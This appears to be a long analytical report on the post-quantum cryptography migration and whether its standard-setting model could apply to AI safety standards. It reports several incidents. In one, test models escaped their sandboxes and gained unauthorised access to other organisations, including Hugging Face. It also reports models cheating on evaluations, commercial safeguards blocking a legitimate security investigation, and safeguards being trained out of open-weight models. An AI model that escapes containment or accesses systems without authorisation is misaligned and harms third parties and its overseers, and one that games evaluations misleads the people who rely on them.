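# The post-quantum cryptography migration as a precedent for adopting AI safety standards

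## The cryptographic migration and what it could show about AI standards

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) consists of methods that run on ordinary computers and should withstand attack by quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers. Since 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, has led the move to PQC from the public-key cryptography that now protects web traffic, payments, software updates and government records. NIST chose new algorithms, published them as standards and set dates for retiring the old ones. Vendors, agencies and foreign governments are partway through the change.

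People who want common safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. Many organisations, most of them with no duty to one another, would have to adopt protective measures before the worst of the harm has occurred, and some would see no immediate return. In cryptography, NIST, a public body, has made some progress on such a task. How much of its method applies to AI depends on what exactly it standardised.

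### What public-key cryptography does

Public-key cryptography lets two parties who have never met communicate securely without having agreed on a secret key beforehand. Each party has a pair of keys and publishes one while keeping the other private. The two main uses are key establishment and digital signatures. In key establishment, two parties agree on a secret key over an open network, then use it with a faster cipher to encrypt their traffic. A digital signature is a cryptographic value that proves who issued a message, program or certificate and that nobody has altered it. A phone checks a signature before it installs an update, and a browser checks one before it accepts that a website belongs to a particular bank.

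Both jobs rest on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. In RSA, the oldest system still in wide use, the owner of a key picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N together with an exponent e. Anyone can encrypt a number m by raising it to the power e and keeping the remainder after division by N. Decrypting it takes a second exponent, which the owner computes from p and q, and which an attacker who could factor N could also compute. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a whole number k, and the public key is the point on a curve that results from adding a fixed starting point to itself k times. Computing the point from k takes a fraction of a second, but recovering k from the point requires solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Gizmodo's *How Should We Prepare for the Looming Quantum Encryption Apocalypse*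 lists this problem and factoring among those that secure today's encryption against even the best supercomputers.

### Shor's algorithm and the recorded data

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found quantum algorithms for factoring and for discrete logarithms. Cryptography that relies on the difficulty of these problems would therefore be secure only until someone built a large enough quantum computer, and no one knew when that would be. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* shows that the number of steps each algorithm takes is polynomial in the length of the input. Doubling the length of a key thus multiplies the attacker's work by a roughly fixed factor, such as eight, so longer keys add little security.

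The factoring algorithm turns the problem into a search for a repeating pattern. If a number x shares no factor with N, the remainders of x, x², x³ and so on after division by N eventually reach 1 and then repeat, in a cycle of length r. This makes x^r − 1 a multiple of N, and if r is even, it splits into (x^(r/2) − 1) times (x^(r/2) + 1). Unless the second bracket is a multiple of N, each bracket shares a factor with N, which Euclid's algorithm can find. With N = 15 and x = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, so r is 4. The brackets are 48 and 50, which share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For an N of several hundred digits, nobody knows a fast way to find r on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can process many exponents in superposition and extract r with a Fourier transform. A closely related procedure solves discrete logarithms, so a quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography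 as well as RSA.

A quantum computer large and reliable enough to break the keys in real use is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), and none exists yet. *Quantum Computing* (US Government Accountability Office, 2026) reports that most industry experts expect one, possibly as soon as the 2030s, but that estimates vary widely because nobody is sure how fast machines will grow or how large they need to be. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Microsoft is among the firms warning that a CRQC could arrive within five years.

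The argument for migrating despite this much uncertainty is that an adversary can record encrypted data today and read it once a CRQC exists, an attack known as "harvest now, decrypt later." AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* recounts that cryptographers saw this danger when Shor's algorithm appeared, and that work on replacements began almost at once. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the presidential order that now drives the federal migration, gives the same reason for acting.

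An inequality that cryptographers associate with Michele Mosca shows whether an organisation will migrate in time. Suppose it needs m years to migrate, its data must stay secret for s years, and a CRQC arrives in t years. If m + s is greater than t, some of its data will become readable while it should still be secret. An agency that takes nine years to migrate and whose files must stay secret for 25 years is safe only if a CRQC is at least 34 years away. GAO cites predictions that one will arrive in 10 to 20 years.

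Signatures are less exposed than encryption. An attacker can't forge one until they have a quantum computer, so recording signatures today gains them little if everyone has stopped trusting the old algorithm by then. The difficult cases are long-lived devices, such as satellites or industrial controllers, whose makers fix the signature check in hardware.

### NIST, its legal reach and its wider following

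NIST issues its cryptographic standards as Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which US federal agencies must follow. According to the front matter of the final transition report by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, NIST's laboratory writes standards for federal information systems outside national security; the National Security Agency oversees the rest. The White House order also calls for a procurement rule that would require many federal contractors to follow the FIPS. NIST cannot compel anyone outside these groups to follow its standards, so a bank in Frankfurt or a browser maker in California may ignore them.

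Few companies choose algorithms other than NIST's, and the reasons matter for any attempt to set AI standards the same way. One reason is that the two ends of a connection have to run the same protocol, as *Post-Quantum Security* (2024) points out, so a company that picked a better algorithm on its own could not use it to communicate with anyone else. Another is that other standards bodies have left the choice to NIST. *Envisioning the Future of Cyber Security in Post-Quantum Era* (2023) found that the International Organization for Standardization, the European body ETSI and the Internet Engineering Task Force were largely waiting for NIST's results before continuing their own work. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) predicted that the US government would use the new algorithms "by rule" and most global commerce "by convention". The US government has since ordered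 the Secretary of State to encourage foreign governments and industry groups to adopt the algorithms that NIST standardised.

NIST called for candidate algorithms in December 2016 and evaluated them in an open competition. In August 2024 it published the first three standards, which cover key establishment and signatures, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). On 27 October 2026 it published the final transition report, which it offers to agencies and technology providers as a basis for planning (NIST, 2026). Under that report, NIST's standards will no longer permit quantum-vulnerable public-key cryptography after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

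### What counts as an AI safety standard

Here, "AI safety standard" means a published requirement, test or practice meant to reduce harm from AI systems, whether voluntary or required by law.

A management process standard covers how an organisation runs itself, including who answers for risk, what staff must document and who signs off a release. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023, is of this type. Two companies can both follow it and still release models that differ greatly in safety.

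A test specifies how to measure a property of a model, such as how much it helps with a cyberattack, and may set a threshold. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) groups product testing, performance and measurement standards separately from process and management standards. In the United States, much of this work falls to CAISSI, NIST's centre for AI testing and standards, which was called CAISI until the US government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in autumn 2026. NIST describes evaluations as a way to compare how models perform on different tasks, but the centre has also documented ways models cheat on them, so a test result is sometimes poor evidence about safety.

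A technical measure is something engineers build into a model or the system around it. Examples in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, which draws on the International AI Safety Report, include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and attaching provenance tags that help investigators trace content.

The new cryptographic standards are unusually complete technical specifications. FIPS 203, the standard for key establishment, specifies an algorithm in enough detail that independently written programs can work together. The need for compatible software did much to help NIST get its standards adopted, but it is mostly absent for AI safety measures. An AI company can install an output filter whether or not its competitors have one. Provenance tags are a partial exception, since a tag is of little use unless other people's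 software can read it.

AI also lacks a single body with the position NIST holds in cryptography. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* weighs several groups that might write international standards: the states that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, those states plus China, and the broad membership of the existing ISO/IEC committee on AI. It rates the Seoul group high on speed of response and expertise but low on legitimacy. Cryptographers have had disputes about NIST, but implementers did not first have to decide whose standard to wait for.

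### Who would have to adopt one

At least three kinds of organisation come between a safety standard and the person using an AI system. A developer trains the model. A cloud host runs it on rented hardware and controls who gets access. A deployer puts it to use, often inside its own product and often without having trained it. Examples of deployers are a hospital with a note-taking assistant and a retailer with a customer-service agent. A company may have only one of these roles or, like the largest AI firms, all three.

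Developers decide what a model learns, while hosts can watch for abuse across many customers and cut off an account. Deployers usually decide which private data and tools a model can reach, but may know very little about its training. A standard addressed to one of them can fail because of what another does, and two competent organisations can still leave a responsibility uncovered. Ivezic (2026), in *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes*, describes such a case. Anthropic was testing the hacking abilities of its models with Irregular, an outside security laboratory, and a misunderstanding left live internet access in test environments that should have been sealed. Three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three other organisations. Neither company noticed at the time; the earliest incident dated from April 2026 and came to light in July.

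Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, make safety standards even harder to adopt. After release, the developer cannot force changes to copies that others run, and a deployer who dislikes a built-in safeguard can try to train it away.

### Earlier comparisons

Other writers have drawn lessons for AI from cryptography and computer security, but usually not from the post-quantum migration. Vermeer's RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), examines encryption products alongside nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. He advises caution about borrowing governance models from encryption, and argues that non-physical assets, such as algorithms and model weights, are much harder to govern than physical ones. Ivezic, a security consultant, compares AI governance mainly with the institutions that grew up around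 software flaws and security audits, and discusses NIST's PQC selection process only briefly. No detailed comparison of the post-quantum migration with the adoption of AI safety standards seems to have been published.

### Four questions for the precedent

Whether the migration is a usable precedent turns on four questions, and the answers need not all point the same way.

AI safeguards may be harder to rank than the algorithms submitted to NIST. Those algorithms were rival ways of doing the same two jobs, and NIST invited researchers to attack them in public, so a successful attack was strong evidence against a candidate. AI safeguards often do different jobs, and developers combine them because they assume each will sometimes fail, so it may not make sense to ask whether refusal training is "better" than an output filter. Help Net Security also reports that security leaders lack dependable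 benchmarks for judging their exposure. Without a ranking, a standards body can still publish a list of acceptable measures, but it has weaker grounds for telling people to drop the one they have.

To set an end date for an old practice, a regulator needs to be able to name the practice and identify where it is used. RSA has a name, a specification and recognisable traces in software, so an agency can search for it. The search is laborious enough that the NCCoE devotes one of its two workstreams to tools for finding where cryptography is in use. "Inadequate testing before release" leaves no such traces. Some AI practices may be definite enough to retire, such as deploying a model with no record of any evaluation. The case for deadlines depends on how many such practices there are and how much harm they account for.

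Outsiders can check compliance with a cryptographic standard more easily than compliance with a management-process standard. A laboratory can feed chosen inputs to a program that implements FIPS 203 and compare the outputs with the correct ones. This shows whether the program follows the specification, but not whether the whole product is secure. An auditor of a management process reads documents and interviews staff, and two auditors may disagree. *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommended a study to guide the choice of bodies that would accredit certifiers, so that certifiers would assess compliance with AI standards consistently. Ivezic argues that an evaluator whom the vendor picks and pays will come to reflect the vendor's interests.

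Most organisations get their cryptography from protocols, software libraries, hardware and cloud services, so when a large supplier switches, many customers switch with it, sometimes without noticing. Moody and colleagues treat these layers separately because each has to move before the ones that depend on it can. AI safety standards might spread the same way, since a small number of developers and cloud hosts serve a very large number of deployers. But customers can also leave those suppliers. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ivezic recounts that when Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from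 the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines and worked through about 17,600 attacker actions in hours. The team had a good reason to switch, but people with bad intentions can do the same.

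## How NIST chose the post-quantum algorithms

In December 2016, NIST invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to submit post-quantum algorithms. It posted the submissions online and explained each round of cuts in a written report. NIST had run similar competitions before. One produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Another produced SHA-3, a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint.

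### What the call asked for

NIST set three criteria in its call: security, cost and performance, and algorithm and implementation characteristics. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon et al., 2022) explains that security mattered most.

NIST defined security by what an attacker can do and what they must still be unable to achieve. For general-purpose encryption and key establishment, the attacker can have any ciphertext except the target decrypted, but must learn nothing about the target's contents. For signatures, the attacker can collect valid signatures on messages of their choice, but must be unable to forge one on a new message. NIST encouraged but did not require submitters to prove that their schemes met these definitions. As the security engineer Ryan Hurst explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), such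 proofs show that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question. The competition gave many people a reason to try to solve these problems.

The second criterion, cost, covered size as well as speed. Alagic and colleagues compared timings on desktop-class processors and on the Cortex-M4, a small chip for embedded devices, then repeated the comparison with 2,000 processor cycles added for every byte sent. Post-quantum keys and signatures are long, so an algorithm that computes quickly can still be slow to use. The third criterion included simplicity, flexibility and whether patents might keep people from using the algorithm.

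### Security categories

Cryptographers usually state a scheme's strength in bits, where breaking an n-bit scheme takes about 2^n operations. In 2016 nobody knew how fast or how expensive a quantum computer's operations would be. NIST therefore defined five strength categories by comparing attacks on a scheme with attacks on AES and SHA hash functions, which cryptographers already understood well. A scheme belongs in category 1 if every attack on it requires at least as many computational resources as a search for an AES-128 key.

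| Category | An attack must cost at least as much as | Estimate in the call, in logic gates on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding an AES-128 key | 2^143 |
| 2 | Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash | 2^146 |
| 3 | Finding an AES-192 key | 2^207 |
| 4 | Finding a collision in a 384-bit hash | 2^210 |
| 5 | Finding an AES-256 key | 2^272 |

A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same fingerprint. For quantum attackers, NIST also assumed a limit on how long one computation could run. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, could in principle find a 128-bit key in about 2^64 steps. But the steps must run one after another, and splitting the search among many machines loses much of the speedup.

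A relative scale stays useful as hardware improves, since cheaper processors make both attacks less expensive. The comparison still takes judgement. The best attacks on some candidates need enormous amounts of memory, while an AES key search needs almost none, so the result depends on how expensive one assumes memory to be. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who worked on several submissions, has disputed NIST's calculation that the smallest version of Kyber, which NIST later chose for key establishment, reaches category 1.

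### From 82 submissions to four

Teams submitted 82 candidates by the deadline in November 2017, and NIST accepted the 69 that met its requirements. In January 2019, after a year of public review, it kept 26. In July 2020 it cut these to 15. Seven were "finalists", which NIST thought would suit most uses and be ready soonest. It kept the other eight as "alternates", some because they inspired great confidence despite being slow, and others because they needed more study. NIST also did not want all its standards to depend on the same mathematics.

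The third round took about 18 months. In July 2022 NIST selected Kyber for key establishment and three signature schemes, Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+, with Dilithium as its main recommendation. It chose SPHINCS+ even though it had been an alternate, and rejected Rainbow, a finalist. The key-establishment schemes BIKE, Classic McEliece, HQC and SIKE went on to a fourth round.

Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. Kyber's version of the problem looks like a set of simultaneous equations. The public key contains a table of numbers A and a list b = As + e, where s is the secret, e is a list of small random errors, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Anyone could find s with school algebra if there were no errors, but the errors make the best practical attacks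 take time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

Kyber builds A from square blocks because a table of unrelated numbers would be slow to compute with. Each block has 256 rows and 256 columns, all determined by a single list of 256 numbers. The smallest version of Kyber arranges the blocks two by two, and the largest four by four. This structure makes Kyber fast and compact, but it also gives attackers something extra to exploit.

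### Two late breaks

Rainbow was one of three signature finalists. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many variables, and a signature is a solution to them. Random quadratic equations are very hard to solve, but the key's owner builds these around a hidden set of vectors that makes them easy to solve. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. The version he attacked had 64 equations in 96 variables. Beullens picked a vector at random and derived linear equations from it. About one time in 16, one of the hidden vectors satisfied those linear equations. He could then use them to eliminate two-thirds of the variables, which left a system small enough to solve.

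The attack recovered the private key for the second-round, category 1 version of Rainbow in an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop. The designers had since enlarged that version slightly. The attack also outperformed all earlier attacks on each of the other versions they had submitted. NIST dropped Rainbow in July.

SIKE reached the fourth round on 5 July 2022, and its short keys made it attractive. It used isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Two parties started from the same curve, and each followed a secret chain of isogenies to a new curve, which it published. Each also published where its chain sent certain agreed points, so that the two could compute a shared secret. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, which exploited this information about the points. Using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published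 in 1997, they could test a guess at one step of the chain and so recover the secret one step at a time.

Their program, running on a single core of an ordinary server processor, broke the category 1 version in about an hour and the category 5 version in less than 21 hours. Its running time was polynomial in the key length, so longer keys could not make the scheme secure.

The attacks on Rainbow and SIKE both came before NIST had standardised either algorithm, which counts in favour of public review. They also show that withstanding years of review can be weak evidence that an algorithm is secure. Rainbow dated from 2005 and the method behind SIKE from 2011, and both had been open to attack in the competition for more than four years. Each was then broken by one or two people with a new idea, without a quantum computer. A break could also have come after deployment. Google and Cloudflare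 had tried SIKE on live browser connections in 2019, but only in a hybrid with an elliptic-curve scheme, so the attack alone did not expose that traffic.

### The standards and the backup

NIST gave the chosen algorithms new names when it standardised them.

| Name in the competition | Name as a standard | Use | Rests on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber | ML-KEM (FIPS 203) | Key establishment | Structured lattices | Final, August 2024 |
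| Dilithium | ML-DSA (FIPS 204) | Signatures | Structured lattices | Final, August 2024 |
| SPHINCS+ | SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) | Signatures | Hash functions | Final, August 2024 |
| Falcon | FN-DSA (FIPS 206) | Signatures | Structured lattices | Not yet final |
| HQC | None yet | Key establishment | Error-correcting codes | Selected March 2025 |

SLH-DSA is the conservative choice for signatures. Its security depends only on a secure hash function, so better attacks on lattices would not weaken it, but its shortest signatures are 7,856 bytes long, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. Falcon's signatures are only about 666 bytes, but signing uses floating-point arithmetic that is hard to implement without leaking information about the key.

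NIST's publication list *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), last updated on 5 August 2026, did not include FIPS 206. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose cryptographers assess reported breaks, still counted only ML-KEM and ML-DSA as NIST's structured-lattice standards in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November.

NIST had no finished alternative to lattices for key establishment. In March 2025 it selected HQC as a backup for ML-KEM because HQC uses different mathematics. The sender hides a message by adding random errors to it, and the private key lets the receiver remove them. Anyone else has to correct errors in what looks like a random code, a problem that cryptographers have studied since the 1970s. HQC is slower than ML-KEM and has larger keys and ciphertexts, so NIST continues to recommend ML-KEM for general use.

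Of the other fourth-round schemes, SIKE had already been broken. BIKE resembles HQC, but NIST had less confidence in the estimates of how often BIKE's decryption fails, and such failures can help an attacker. Classic McEliece has a long record of resisting attack, but its public keys start at about 260,000 bytes. HQC shares one concern with the lattice schemes, because it also uses a repeating algebraic structure to keep its keys short.

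NIST opened another competition for signatures in 2022, mainly to find schemes that do not depend on structured lattices. Fourteen candidates reached the second round, according to NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*. In December 2025, during that round, Liu (2025), writing for NIST in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, urged outsiders to keep attacking the candidates and to look for errors in their security proofs.

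Nine signature schemes survived the second round, as Moody, Alagic and colleagues reported in *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (2026): FAEST, HAWK, MAYO, MQOM, QR-UOV, SDitH, SNOVA, SQIsign and UOV. NIST dropped CROSS, LESS, Mirath, PERK and RYDE. The nine span four mathematical families, and only HAWK uses lattices, according to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026). NIST expects the third round to last about two years, so any resulting standard is some way off. HSToday's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Algorithms for Third Review* gives the same estimate.

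The list shows that NIST did not rule out whole fields because of the 2022 breaks. UOV is the older design on which Rainbow was based. SQIsign uses isogenies, as SIKE did, but does not publish the extra points that made the attack on SIKE possible. SQIsign's designers have also used the mathematics of that attack to make signatures faster.

### Where trust in NIST had failed

NIST ran its competition in the open partly because of its experience with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator it had standardised in 2006 without an open process. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it. Programs use such generators to make keys, so anyone who can predict the output can work out the keys.

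The generator used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. From its internal state s, it computed the point sQ and output most of that point's x-coordinate. It then computed sP and used the x-coordinate as its next state. If whoever picked the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, they can take one block of output and try all 65,536 values of the 16 bits that the generator held back. This gives them a short list of candidates for sQ. Multiplying the right one by d gives sP, which reveals the next state and lets them predict all later output.

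Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, pointed out in 2007 that the generator could contain a back door. NIST left it in the standard until 2013, when reporters used documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to describe an NSA effort to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the generator and removed it the following year. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) states that the NSA put a back door in it.

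The affair revived suspicion of the elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000, including P-256, which much of the web uses for its certificates. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the Go programming language, explains that their designers derived each curve from the hash of an arbitrary "seed" number. Hashing prevents a designer from choosing a curve directly, but someone who secretly knew how to break certain curves could keep trying seeds until one yielded a weak curve. The seeds came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who reportedly made them in 1997 by hashing a phrase that he later could not remember. In 2023 Valsorda offered a bounty for the phrase.

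No one had found the phrase because it did not exist. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its internal models had taken under half an hour to trace the seeds to an ordinary random-number generator initialized from the clock. Valsorda reproduced the result. This finding makes a back door much less plausible, because an honest designer would have produced seeds this way. Still, users had waited 26 years for an explanation that the NSA could easily have given if it had kept better records.

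The post-quantum competition removed the conditions that led to both episodes. Named teams, most of them outside the US government, designed the algorithms, and NIST required them to explain where the constants came from. Outsiders could attack the designs for years before anyone had to use them.

NIST still made the final choices, and it consults the NSA in private. Bernstein sued it in 2022 for records of how it had decided. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), he also objects to defending lattice schemes on the grounds that no better attacks are *known*, which he calls a "glaring risk-management error". Bernstein had a stake in the outcome, since NIST rejected his own lattice scheme, NTRU Prime. But the example of SIKE supports his point, because no serious attack on it was known until the month it was broken.

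### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Until 2026, few people attacked the candidates, and almost all of them were specialists. AI models have since greatly increased the amount of work that goes into these attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports the most damaging published result against a remaining candidate. Anthropic's researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, which relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden correspondence between two lattices. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but had not established whether anyone could find one.

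For HAWK-256, the smallest size, the expected number of operations needed to recover the key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The attack remains impractical against larger keys. To restore the intended security, HAWK's designers would have to double the size of its keys, which would remove much of its appeal. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the person directing it was not an expert in lattice cryptography. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic told the designers in June and NIST's public mailing list in July, and it published code demonstrating the attack, which others can run to check the result.

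The same research produced a faster attack on a version of AES-128 weakened from ten rounds to seven. NIST defines its security categories by comparison with AES, so a serious attack on AES would disrupt the whole scale. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, and it does not extend to the full cipher. The model took a week to devise the attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking that it was correct. If that ratio persists, checking attacks will limit the pace of public review more than finding them will.

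Public review also has to deal with false alarms. On 3 August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services submitted a paper claiming a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which, if correct, would have had grave consequences for lattice-based cryptography. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) reported by 15 August that others had found critical errors in the paper.

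#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. NIST based the key sizes for ML-KEM and ML-DSA on estimates of how much computation the best known lattice attacks would need, not on the hypothesis. However, theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that some lattice problems are hard in the worst case, and those arguments no longer support that conclusion.

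The refutation also suggests a new kind of attack, so far only theoretical, that translates a lattice problem into logical conditions and applies the new algorithm to them. Smart (2026) works this out in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a note that ChatGPT wrote at his prompting. For a simplified problem whose secret contains only zeros and ones, the exponent in the running time shrinks from roughly N to N/√log N, where N measures the size of the translated problem. Even when N is 65,536, √log N is only 4, and the algorithm's overheads are so large that the note finds no realistic size at which it would outperform existing attacks.

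#### The quantum attack on structured lattices

A stronger theoretical result followed on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattices that CIRG had received two weeks earlier. The most prominent contains a quantum algorithm that exploits the kind of block structure found in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For a fixed number of blocks with n rows each, its running time grows as n^O(log n), far more slowly than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected.

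With n at 256, n^(log n) alone is only 2^64, but the exponent also contains very large factors that the formula doesn't show. CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards, which is vastly more than older attacks need. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports that Cloudflare put the requirement at billions of error-corrected qubits or more, while today's machines have around thousands of qubits of any kind.

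Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, attributes the gap mainly to block size. The speed-up appears when the blocks are extremely large, but the standards use small, fixed-size ones. ML-KEM and ML-DSA gain strength by adding blocks, not by enlarging them, so the new formula does not directly show how much security a larger version adds. Ryan, who works at the security firm Trail of Bits, still thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the standards' keys, but he advises users to change nothing for now because a mistake in a hurried replacement is the greater danger.

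CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon but does not know whether improvements will make the real standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the migration, since a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than this attack needs. It also urges NIST to standardise more algorithms with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. This advice strengthens the case for HQC and the remaining non-lattice signatures.

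Some of Anthropic's findings were reassuring. The company reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. NIST dropped its only unstructured-lattice candidate, FrodoKEM, in 2022.

#### Findings that nobody has published

The process has always depended on outsiders being able to read an attack and test it, which they could not do with the findings announced in December 2026. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the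 findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

Cryptographers had to infer the rest. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA tolerated RSA and the larger curve P-384 for the time being but wanted agencies to find and replace 256-bit curves. He concluded that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's older guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA. If Valsorda is right, the NSA's old seeds are probably not the cause, since his list includes Curve25519, whose designer publicly explained every constant.

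NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that this assurance seems to cover only the published lattice research and that NIST did not address the private disclosures. The NSA's urgency surprised Schneier, who noted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new.

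Valsorda is somewhat reassured by the lattice papers because the AI companies have evidently been attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and have found nothing stronger than this theoretical result. His inference assumes that they would have published a stronger result, but in the same week they were withholding their findings about the cryptography that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are meant to replace.

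## Whether AI safety measures can be chosen the same way

NIST could rule out Rainbow and SIKE quickly because anyone could confirm they were broken by running the published attacks and recovering a private key. A competition like NIST's depends on four conditions. The candidates must do the same job, so that one can replace another. Everyone must agree beforehand on what counts as a break. The threat must stay the same long enough for judges to compare the candidates against it. Outsiders must have enough access to attack the candidates and some reward for succeeding.

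### Candidates with the same job

Every key-establishment candidate generated a pair of keys, used the public key to wrap a fresh secret, and used the private key to unwrap it. An engineer could replace one candidate with another by calling different code and allowing for longer messages. NIST could therefore compare the candidates on security, speed and size.

AI safeguards differ in purpose, and even those that share a purpose can be hard to compare. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Progent and Conseca, two systems that restrict what AI agents may do. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by sending email or running programs. Progent lets users change the restrictions through their requests, while Conseca uses a more structured arrangement of two agents. Their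 designers never stated a common guarantee for both systems to provide, so there is no agreed basis for calling one better.

A safeguard's performance also depends on the model it protects. ML-KEM computes the same function on every server, but a training method that makes one model refuse dangerous requests may work less well on another. Competition organizers would have to test each safeguard on several models and decide how much weight to give each model's results.

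### What counts as a break

Cryptographers express NIST's requirement that an attacker learn nothing from a ciphertext as a game. For key establishment, a referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key and a ciphertext. The referee then tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over the secret inside that ciphertext or a random string of the same length. The attacker may still have other ciphertexts decrypted, and must guess which of the two they received. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is |P(correct guess) − 1/2|. The scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power has more than a negligible advantage.

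This definition places no limit on the attacker's methods. Zhang (2026) points out in *What AI Cannot Solve* that the definition already covers attackers who use AI.

Villa and colleagues try to write a similar game for AI systems. They divide a system's life into a learning phase and a phase in which it answers prompts, then list what an attacker might do, such as inspecting the model, planting training data or altering a prompt. The attacker wins by producing a result that violates a condition φ, which combines conditions for helpfulness and harmlessness. One proof in this framework shows that existing ways of keeping training data confidential conflict with the system's usefulness.

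However, the framework takes φ as given. Villa and colleagues argue that nobody can define correctness or usefulness algorithmically for a general-purpose system. If someone asks an assistant when their next meeting is, the answer "the one after your current meeting" is correct but useless. Harmlessness depends on the views of users and societies, and without regulation the developer decides what it means. The value of a proof that a system satisfies φ therefore depends on the choice of φ.

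Researchers who test safeguards face the same difficulty. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how early studies searched a model's answers for particular phrases, while later ones asked a second language model to judge whether an answer was harmful. Many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless one. A safeguard that contains a filter similar to the judge can score nearly perfectly and still miss everything the judge misses. Non-specialists also struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Testers must check usefulness as well, since a model that refuses every request would pass any test of harmlessness.

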